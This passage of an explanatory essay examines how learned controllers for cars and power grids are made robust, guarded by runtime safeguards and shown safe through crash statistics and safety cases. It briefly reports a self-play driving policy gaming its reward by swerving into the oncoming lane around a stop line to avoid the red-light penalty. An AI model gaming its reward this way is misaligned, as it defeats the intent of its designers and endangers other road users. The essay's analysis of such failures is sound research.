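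The policy never trained on human driving, but it beat the previous best systems on three standard driving benchmarks. One of them, Waymax, uses scenes recorded on real roads. Across 44,097 of these scenes, the policy had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the rest to the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with a collision.

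The result supports the rival view, but not against every kind of worst-case training. Gigaflow had no opponent rewarded for causing crashes, but *TerraZero* (2026) attributes its robustness to self-play combined with random variation, which is one of the methods in the table. The training also focused on informative moments by discarding up to 80% of the experience, mostly ordinary driving that taught the network little.

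Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't describe a test against such an opponent either. KataGo also became very strong through self-play, but it lost to attackers trained to exploit it. Gigaflow's policy may be harder to exploit because its traffic was more varied than KataGo's opponents, but only an attack could show whether it is.

### What the driving simulator leaves out

In simulated traffic, the Gigaflow policy drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents. The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers. But in this test, every road user was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform among people.

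The policy also receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users directly. Gigaflow adds some noise and hides some information, but *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any sensors on a real car could supply this data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

This omission covers many of the failures on real roads. Gigaflow's simulated world contains lanes, road edges, stop lines, traffic lights and other road users, and it represents fixed obstacles as parked vehicles. It has no police officers directing traffic by hand and no floodwater, so more driving in it can't teach a policy what deep water looks like. A row of cones would matter only if another program had already translated it into a closed lane.

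Researchers have begun to narrow the gap. *Pictura* draws a simplified camera view from the simulator's data, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains from images. But simplified views like *Pictura*'s leave out details such as texture and reflections, which a driver needs to recognise water on a road.

Another gap concerns the other drivers. Sisask and colleagues tried to build a system like Gigaflow for Tartu, Estonia. Their policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow's scored 93. They used networks a tenth of the size and far less simulated driving, at most 630 years' worth, so the low score doesn't refute the earlier result, and their detailed account of the failures is more informative than the score.

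In 63 test scenes, two cars approached a junction at speeds that would have made them collide, and one of them faced a give-way line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car with priority gave way. When the researchers hid the lines, the outcome changed in only one scene. Training included no penalty for ignoring these lines, and the cars learned to cooperate by some other rule. That works when both cars share a policy, but a human driver with priority would expect the other car to stop.

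In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined, the policy also avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the end of the stop line. Preparing the policy for changed road conditions wouldn't correct this faulty reward. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the reward, which is separate from uncertainty about road conditions.

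Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, agree that pure self-play can produce driving habits that don't fit with people's. They added 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training, and the resulting policies coordinated with human trajectories they had not trained on. If this holds up on real roads, a small amount of human data may be enough to fix private conventions.

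Self-play may also need scale before it has any advantage. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained alone in simulated traffic with one that shared the road with up to ten copies of itself. The self-play policy was about as good on average but not consistently better, even though it received twice as many training updates.

### The price of caution

Like Pan and colleagues' grid agent, two other controllers did better in undisturbed conditions after robust training. The stability penalty raised the humanoid's undisturbed reward by 26%, and adversarial training slightly improved the voltage controller. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks exposed their controller to difficult situations it would otherwise have explored too little. This kind of benefit should shrink as ordinary training gets closer to the best possible policy.

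In other cases robustness has drawbacks. A second version of the stability penalty lowered the walker's undisturbed reward by about 3%, and the Go network became weaker at normal play after nine rounds of defence. Under other attacks, the voltage controller trained with PGD sometimes used its equipment about 40% more often than under the one it was trained on. This kept the voltage within limits, but frequent switching wears out equipment.

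Giving up some performance for safety can be worthwhile. *Argus* (2026) compares two self-play drivers. The more cautious one reached about a quarter fewer goals per car (8.68 against 11.21) but drove about nine times as far per infraction (105.9 km against 11.6 km). A taxi company would probably accept that trade, though the two drivers also differed in other ways.

Caution can also be dangerous, because other drivers may not expect a car to slow down or stop. *Argus* tested its self-play driver in a different simulator, where other vehicles hit it from behind in 147 scenes. After further training in recorded traffic, the number fell to 13, and the overall driving score rose from 61.1 to 89.3. Recorded cars may not brake for the car in front as a person would, so some of the improvement could come from adapting to the test. But if the original driver was hit because it braked too readily,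 training it to be more cautious would have made the problem worse.

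## What protects a controller in conditions its designers did not foresee?

Worst-case training does not fully support the claim that a controller is safe in unforeseen conditions, because it covers only the disturbances that the designers thought to include. Any guarantee holds only within what *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a "predefined uncertainty set".

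In practice, the sets of disturbances are often narrow. According to *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026), researchers mostly use one type of set, which limits the size of the disturbance by a standard measure of distance. This type represents sensor drift much better than it represents a flooded road.

Enlarging the uncertainty set doesn't solve the problem. If the set allowed anything at all to happen, every action would have the same terrible worst case, and comparing worst cases would give no basis for choosing between them.

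### Learning what causes what

A controller might cope with unforeseen changes if it has learned how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and how strongly. It can therefore predict the result of a deliberate change, which a record of past correlations often can't. In the theorem, a shift is a change to one or more variables that leaves the other causal links intact. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible one. If the regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, the agent's choices determine the probabilities in the causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$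 when $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

Their proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. In the transmission line example, running the line near its limit is better than redispatching as long as the chance of a fault is below about 1.2%. Suppose we tell a perfectly adaptable controller that somebody will cause a fault on purpose with probability $m$, and we raise $m$ until the controller redispatches. If $p$ is the ordinary fault rate, the total chance of a fault is

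$$p(1-m) + m$$

A switch at $m = 0.68\%$ means that $p$ is 0.5%. If we then impose a storm, the controller redispatches at once, and it runs the line near its limit again only if we tell it that a new device will prevent at least 61% of faults. We can infer from these choices that storms cause faults and that the fault rate in a storm is 3%.

This form of robustness is demanding because the agent has to adapt to shifts in every relevant variable. The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred, but Richens and Everitt point out that unannounced shifts are harder to handle, so the same knowledge is necessary for those too. They also assume that the agent's action doesn't change its environment, so their result doesn't cover most driving and grid control. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes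 that assumption. Its short early version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a car that affects traffic by occupying a lane, but covers only optimal policies, which real controllers rarely have.

The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit several causal explanations equally well, no learning method can identify the right one without further assumptions. The theorem also doesn't cover a shift that adds a new variable to the environment, such as flood depth when the simulator had no water.

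Rare events are another weak point. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue sequences of goals in an environment like a Markov decision process. If the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to $n$ stages, its policy determines each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

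$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an outcome with a probability of 50%. For an outcome with a probability of 1%, it is at most 1.5 points, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues note that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions, but those matter most to a safety engineer. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which isn't true after a fatal crash. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the model recovered from them is less accurate.

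A controller that already had a causal model could use it to work out what had changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe a planner that assigns probabilities both to the current state and to the shift that may have occurred, and updates them after each observation. They prove that a standard family of planning methods still applies. But the designers have to supply the set of possible shifts, so the planner may not account for one they did not foresee. Observations may also fit more than one shift. If a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time, something may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning every tail into heads and half the heads into tails.

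### Checking each action

Designers can also leave the policy as it is and add a runtime safeguard, a separate check that can block or replace its actions during operation. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It works like this:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A separate program predicts the result, using its own model of the car or grid.
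3. If the predicted result stays within the safety limits, the system carries out the action.
4. If it doesn't, a simpler, trusted controller supplies a different action.

The trusted controller doesn't have to drive well or run the grid cheaply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement for systems whose learned parts are too complex to verify as a whole.

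Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, add a step that lets the learned policy revise a rejected action once. They prove that the final action is always safe under three conditions. The check must never approve an unsafe action. The system must start in a state where the backup has a safe action, and that action must always lead to another such state. Finally, the safety software must operate only in the conditions its designers validated it for.

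None of these conditions concerns the learned policy, so they can hold even if it is badly trained or under attack. The designers have to define the harm, such as a collision or an overloaded line, but they don't have to list everything that might cause it. That makes a safeguard much better suited to unforeseen conditions than an uncertainty set. However, the last condition leaves the safeguard partly exposed to unforeseen conditions, because the safeguard relies on its own assumptions about the world.

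An earlier design, Perception Simplex, shows how this works in a car. Its safety program uses lidar and a conventional algorithm to detect obstacles. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Low objects therefore have to be closer before detection is certain, which limits how fast the car can safely drive.

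Suppose the car is certain to detect an obstacle at 50 m, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance in metres is $0.5v + v^2/12$, with $v$ in metres per second, so it can stop in time from speeds up to about 78 km/h. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration, it needs 89 m to stop from that speed and would hit the obstacle even if the lidar program worked perfectly.

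Predictions are harder still on a grid. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain that it is easy to keep an action within its limits but difficult to keep the resulting state within limits, because power flows respond in complicated ways. They warn that constraints satisfied in theory may be violated in deployment, partly because the simulation model differs from the real system. Penalizing unsafe actions during training is simpler, but it only discourages them.

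### A safeguard on a simulated grid

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a safeguard in Grid2Op, the simulator used in the grid competitions. A learned policy proposes either disconnecting a line or doing nothing, and the safeguard simulates the next step. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the safeguard blocks the proposal and the controller does nothing.

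Malik trained the controllers on the 14-bus grid and stress-tested them there with forced line outages. They then controlled a larger grid without retraining. Every run lasted at most 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours of grid time. The table gives averages, with each line's load as a percentage of its limit:

| Design | Stress test: steps survived | Stress test: peak load | Stress test: actions blocked | Larger grid: peak load | Larger grid: actions blocked |
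|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no safeguard | 50 | 121% | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| Single policy with safeguard | 158 | 114% | 23.6 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Two-level policy, no safeguard | – | – | – | 98% | 0 |
| Two-level policy with safeguard | 200 | 85% | 0.25 | 87% | 12.4 |

In the stress test, adding the safeguard to the single policy tripled its survival time. Peak load still averaged 114%, even though the safeguard was supposed to keep every line below its limit. The safeguard could block a harmful action, but it could not relieve an overload that an outage had already caused, and its only fallback was to do nothing. It therefore did not meet the condition that the backup must always have a safe action.

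The combined design survived every stress test, but its safeguard blocked an action only about once every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the two-level policy. Malik gives no stress-test result for that policy alone, so the experiment can't confirm this.

On the larger grid, all four designs survived the full 200 steps, and the single policy without a safeguard did about as well as the combined design. The controllers could therefore transfer to a new grid in that test, but the results don't show that the safeguard helped them. On another unfamiliar grid, the combined design lasted an average of 190 steps.

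A safeguard that blocks bad actions appears to be a poor substitute for a policy that chooses good ones. In a separate test on the 14-bus grid without forced outages, random actions with a safeguard lasted 102 steps, while the learned single policy lasted 164 steps without the safeguard and 188 with it.

These figures deserve caution. Malik's single-author preprint describes the safeguard-only design as a learned policy in one place and as random actions in another, and it still contains an instruction to replace the placeholder charts. The safeguard also made its predictions with the simulator's own model, an advantage no controller on a real grid would have.

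Even an accurate version of this safeguard could miss a major failure. It checks how heavily the lines are loaded, but in the Spanish blackout the lines were lightly loaded and the voltage was too high. It also checks only one step ahead, and Malik acknowledges that overloads can take longer to develop.

Simulating every possible action takes time, so *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* uses a neural network to predict which actions risk an overload, and considers only a small set of promising ones. A safeguard that relied on this kind of prediction would be faster, but because it would be learned, it could also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

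### How independent is Waymo's check?

Waymo's cars already have a learned safeguard. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

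Physical limits are easy to write down, but traffic law often depends on context, such as whether a police officer's gesture overrides a red light. A simple formula can't capture this, which is a good reason to use AI in the check. But the more judgement the check requires, the harder it is to prove that the check is right.

A safety check protects more when its errors are unrelated to those of the driving software. Suppose the software proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 difficult situations, and the check misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in a million difficult situations. If a tenth of the software's errors come from a misunderstanding that the check shares, the check misses those too, and a dangerous path gets through about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

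Waymo's December 2025 post suggests that some sharing between the driving software and the check on its paths is likely. Waymo says there that its large shared network generates both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". The network also produces the descriptions of objects and roads that make validation possible. The version installed in the cars has the same structure. If the check receives the same description of the scene as the driving software, it can reject a path through a wall the network detected, but not a path through a wall the network missed.

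According to Bansal and colleagues, safety certification standards forbid a safety layer from using information from learned components that nobody can verify. Their own design makes an exception for lane detection, because an error there can't spread to the obstacle detection that the safety layer checks. Waymo hasn't published enough detail to show whether its layer meets a similar condition. In April 2026, four months after the December post, one of its cars drove into floodwater, so the layer either approved the path or failed to intervene in time.

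A spare computer helps protect a controller against broken hardware, but not against conditions its designers did not foresee. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two onboard computing systems, either of which can take over if the other develops a fault. But if both systems run the same software on the same sensor data, they will make the same mistake about deep water.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues that one large network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is not enough for cars. He told Axios that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead over newer rivals. The argument for a separate check on the network is still sound, though it is stronger when the check doesn't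 depend on that network.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A safeguard could also activate when the situation looks unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception program state the conditions in which it is reliable and report "unknown" when they no longer hold. The rest of the system can then slow down or use another sensor.

Engineers can try to detect unforeseen conditions by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. The networks should give similar answers on an ordinary road, but their answers may diverge on an unfamiliar one. Bansal and colleagues point out that methods of this kind can flag unreliable outputs but can't guarantee safety. Networks with the same gap in their training data may all give the same wrong answer.

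Detection protects a controller only if the unfamiliar condition changes something the detector measures, and if false alarms are rare enough for the system to act on every alarm. Jin reports in *Robustness → Antifragility* that a detector recognised about 85% of new types of attack in data from industrial control systems. Suppose such a detector checks 10,000 periods, one of which contains an attack, and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. It would raise about 100 false alarms, so any given alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being real, and a grid operator couldn't disconnect equipment every time.

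Unfamiliar conditions also aren't necessarily dangerous. A parade float may be unlike anything in a car's training data but easy to avoid, while a familiar row of cones may mark a lane the car must not enter.

### Stopping and asking for help

Once a system recognises trouble, it needs something safe to do. Waymo (2020) lists as its fallback a "minimal risk condition", in which the car transitions to a safe stop. This works only where standing still is safe. Stopping at the kerb usually reduces the danger, but stopping on a railway crossing or in a fast lane may increase it.

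A safe stop can depend on much earlier decisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safeguards mainly check for immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its route and avoid restricted areas. Without this check, a car could make a series of moves that are each safe but lead it into a flooded district with no safe way out.

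A power grid has no safe stop equivalent to a car pulling over. Demand and generation keep changing, so an arrangement that was safe ten minutes ago may not be safe now. Disconnecting customers can relieve an overload, but it causes some of the harm the operator is trying to prevent, and in the Iberian blackout it raised the voltage further. The closest thing to a safe stop is to keep spare capacity available and switch to a conventional controller before an emergency develops. This costs money even on days when nothing goes wrong.

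A system that asks a person for help usually needs a safe state too, because it has to wait for the answer. A car at the kerb can wait two minutes, but a grid in a voltage cascade can't wait that long. Enough people also have to be available to answer, which is hardest to ensure when one event affects many units at once, as when requests backed up during San Francisco's power cut.

### Could a safeguard replace a robust policy?

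If a safeguard can keep any policy safe, developers might not need robust training at all. Bansal and colleagues' proof supports this view because it places no requirements on the learned policy. A test by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, also supports it. Their safeguard kept a path-following robot safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a controller that had learned by imitation and had no safety guarantee of its own.

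But the system's usefulness then depends on the safeguard. In a Simplex design, the learned controller may operate only in states from which the backup is certain to recover. If engineers can prove this for only a small part of the safe states, the backup will take over too often. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing among several backups and adjusting the safe region to current conditions. They note that safeguards that instead correct each action slightly can cause chattering, where the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

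Perception Simplex can override the learned software only by bringing the car to a full stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the car overcautious even when the software is working properly. A robust policy reduces these drawbacks because it seldom puts the system in a state where the safeguard has to act.

The safeguard also relies on sensors and a model, and either can be wrong. If it shares sensors with the policy, the same false readings can cause errors in both. An attacker could also exploit an overcautious safeguard, for example by creating a false obstacle that makes every passing car stop.

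The best argument for safeguards is that they can be far simpler to verify than learned controllers. An engineer can read the formula for a stopping distance, test its assumptions and measure the brakes. Bansal and colleagues note that formal verification methods don't scale to the neural networks in modern driving systems. So a developer with limited time may gain more from a well-tested braking check than from another round of adversarial training.

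That argument is strong for cars at moderate speeds, where braking is a reliable response to most obstacles. It is much weaker for a grid that has just lost a line, because doing nothing may leave another line overloaded and the right remedy depends on what has failed. The policy therefore has to find a good action before a safeguard can approve it.

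## What evidence would show that a learned controller is safe enough to deploy?

A developer who has trained a policy for bad conditions and added a safeguard still has to show that the resulting system is safe. The most obvious evidence is a long record without accidents. Driverless cars now have a long record, and simple statistics show how much it can prove.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car has the same small chance $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and the miles are independent of each other. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a fatal crash is

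$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Statisticians usually rule out any value of $p$ that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves $e^{-pn} = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 million miles with no fatal crash, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of fatal crashes is below 3 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how much test driving would show that autonomous vehicles are reliable. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting $3/n$ equal to that rate, and using the more exact 2.996 instead of 3, gives 275 million failure-free miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.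 A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even then, the record would show only that the cars were no worse than the average driver.

Injuries are much easier to count because they are more common. The report, from the research organisation RAND, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. By the same rule, a car would need to drive just under 4 million miles without an injury to match that rate.

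In 2016 the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the others. The Waymo car wasn't at fault, but a count of fatal crashes regardless of fault has to include this one. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

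### Waymo's record against human drivers

For less severe crashes the evidence is much stronger. Waymo publishes the following rates, in crashes per million miles up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

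Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected from the human benchmark, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true average could be almost nine. Even that would be 85% below the benchmark, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The human benchmark is harder to get right than Waymo's own figures. Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where the cars operate, and divide by the miles that people drive there. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The weighting matters because the resulting benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

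They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles count, just as a Waymo car counts whenever it collides with another vehicle. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's figure with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

The researchers raise the human injury crash rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. This correction favours Waymo, and it comes from national data, although underreporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

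The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a comparable crash rate for them. However, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

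Most of this analysis comes from Waymo, although journals have reviewed its methods and anyone can download the data. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company for publishing its data, on a page where Waymo lists its research partners. His praise supports Waymo's openness more than any particular number. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and because catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge. Both limit how far the result extends, but neither is a reason to doubt that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile on the streets where they now drive.

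### Where counting fails

The $3/n$ rule assumes that every mile tests the same controller. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that road safety researchers commonly do this for features such as automatic emergency braking, and notes that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. The fleet drove only about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months to collect 275 million miles, and Waymo replaced its software much sooner.

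How much of the driving record still applies after an update depends on what the update changed and how that change interacts with the rest of the system, and a count of miles shows neither. Discarding the whole record after every update would be too strict, because most of the system stays the same. But in August 2025, a new way of predicting other drivers' intentions was enough to make cars drive past stopped school buses.

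The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when thousands of cars share a policy. Suppose two fleets both average one crash per million miles. In the first, the crashes are unrelated, so 100 million miles will contain about 100 of them. In the second, a shared fault causes all the crashes, 100 at once, on average every 100 million miles. The second fleet has a 37% chance of completing its first 100 million miles without a crash, and its developer would then think it extremely safe.

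Rare conditions cause a similar problem. Only driving in floods shows how well the cars handle them, and a fleet that has driven through ten floods without a failure could still have as high as a 26% chance of failing in the next. Waymo's comparison can't show how its cars would handle snow, because none of the cities it includes has much. It also covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few miles on freeways.

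Crash statistics leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to cause a crash. The cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the ones that passed school buses hit nobody, so these errors would not have changed any of the rates in the table, however often the cars made them.

Counting failures in random trials is least informative when there is an adversary, because the trials measure how often failures happen by chance and an adversary causes them deliberately. Fan and colleagues' small robot completed 20 ordinary runs without a failure, which by the usual calculation puts its failure rate below 14%, but it left the track in almost every run under attack. More ordinary runs would have lowered the calculated limit without making the robot harder to attack.

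Operating experience can't quickly show that a power grid controller is safe, even without an adversary. To show with 95% confidence that a controller causes a national blackout less than once in 20 years, an operator would need 60 years of service without one. A simulator can run thousands of years of operation in a few days, but the results are evidence only about the simulated grid.

### What a good record is worth

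Waymo's record shows that replacing human drivers with its cars has so far reduced injuries by a wide margin on the roads they use. It also gives some support to Waymo's software development process, which has produced many releases with good results.

Demanding too much proof can also do harm by delaying a safer controller. A RAND study cited by Waymo modelled the early deployment of cars only slightly safer than human drivers, and found that it prevented more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. This argument is persuasive where a comparison with human drivers, like Waymo's, already shows an improvement. It is much weaker for a new controller with no record, because nobody yet knows whether it is better than what it replaces. It is weaker still for grids, where conventional control already keeps large blackouts rare and leaves a learned controller less room to improve.

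Waymo says that before each release, it decides whether its cars are safe enough using its safety framework and a safety case. It then uses the crash record to check those decisions, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### A safety case for floodwater

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. It also lists the assumptions behind the evidence, and a good safety case states what would prove the claim wrong.

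Take the claim that a car does not enter impassable water. As it stands, this is too vague to test, so a developer might narrow it to standing water more than 15 cm deep, on roads with speed limits of up to 40 mph. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 62 m to stop from 40 mph. An outline of the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
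|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects the water at least 62 m ahead | Recorded approaches to pools of known depth, by day, at night and in rain | The pools look like real floods | Still water at night that the car takes for wet asphalt |
| Having detected the water, the car stops or turns away | Runs in simulation and on a closed course, some with traffic close behind | Simulated traffic behaves like real traffic | A run in which the car slows down but drives in |
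| A separate check blocks any path into the water | Tests in which engineers deliberately propose bad paths | The check has its own way of detecting water | One error that misleads both the policy and the check |
| Cars stay away from roads that are likely to flood | Past forecasts compared with past floods | Floods follow heavy rain | A burst water main |

The $3/n$ rule is useful again because each row concerns a particular kind of event. To claim that the car fails to stop in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches, the developer needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure, all similar to those the car will meet in service. Waiting for 3,000 real floods is impractical, so most of the runs would come from a simulator. The developer would then be assuming that the simulated water is realistic, and would need separate evidence for that.

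The outline also helps the developer learn more from an accident. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the water but drove into it, which would refute the second row but not the first. The developer would then know to question the tests of the car's decisions before those of its sensors. If the developer updated the policy, it would have to repeat the runs in the second row, but the comparison of forecasts with floods would still be valid.

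But a safety case can cover only what its writers think to include. They usually work for the developer, who wants to release the product, and a missing row is harder to notice than a bad result. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against its safety criteria, so the software with the school-bus fault must have passed. Outsiders can point out a missing row only if they can read the case, so developers have a strong reason to let independent reviewers see it.

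### Methods for learned components

Several published methods describe what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many hazards and pitfalls for it to address. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. For robustness, it mainly requires developers to explain how they have dealt with conditions such as unusual weather, sensor faults and objects missing from the training data.

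ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misreads an image of deep water. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think the remaining risk is small. This is close to the problem of distribution shift, but a developer can't use the standard to work out how many unknown hazards are left.

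Neither standard deals specifically with how a neural network learns. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) filled part of this gap with a process for collecting evidence while developers build a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The requirements have to include robustness as well as performance. For example, a requirement for detecting pedestrians would have to specify the light and weather in which it holds.

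*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, together with ISO 21448, to a learned pedestrian detector for an emergency braking system. Following AMLAS produces 34 items of safety evidence. That is a lot of work for one component with a narrow task, and a policy that does all the driving would need far more.

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit AMLAS neatly, because AMLAS treats collecting data and training a model as separate stages. An engineer can check a set of pedestrian photographs before training begins, but a reinforcement learning policy produces its own data by acting, so that data depends on what the policy has already learned. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS to such policies, points out that the reward function belongs to the training stage but also affects which states the policy explores, and therefore the data. Suppose training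 is required to include 500 approaches to deep water. A policy that learns early to avoid low-lying streets may never make them, even if the simulator contains plenty of floods.

The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has so far been applied only to an example in which a delivery vehicle drives to a goal. Its developers plan a larger demonstration with a physical robot. They will then have to show that evidence from a simulator still holds in the real world, which is the hardest part of the safety case for grid and car controllers.

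Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, propose a test that could supply evidence for the verification stage. They start a fixed policy from many neighbouring states and measure how quickly the resulting paths separate. If paths that start within a region separate at an average rate of at most $\sigma$ per step, then after $T$ steps

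$$\text{final distance} \le e^{\sigma T} \times \text{initial distance}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $T = 20$, an initial error of 10 cm can grow to at most 74 cm. They also record where the runs end. If many runs end at the same point away from the goal, they start new runs there to test whether the policy can ever leave. This can reveal a trap that the average reward does not show, and they report finding serious flaws in policies that looked successful when judged by reward alone.

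The test has to follow the policy from every state, which is possible for a robot on a small map but not for a grid with $10^{21}$ arrangements. It also estimates $\sigma$ by comparing neighbouring points, so it could underestimate the separation if the policy changes its action abruptly between them. For a real controller, the test would be most useful on a simplified model of one manoeuvre.

### What European law requires

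According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, which includes, where appropriate, measures against false training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. The Act allows backup systems as a way to achieve robustness.

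The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't say how much is enough. The Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research, which use some of the same words differently. Until there are agreed measurements, a developer will probably have to argue that its system is robust enough, and a safety case is a natural form for that argument.

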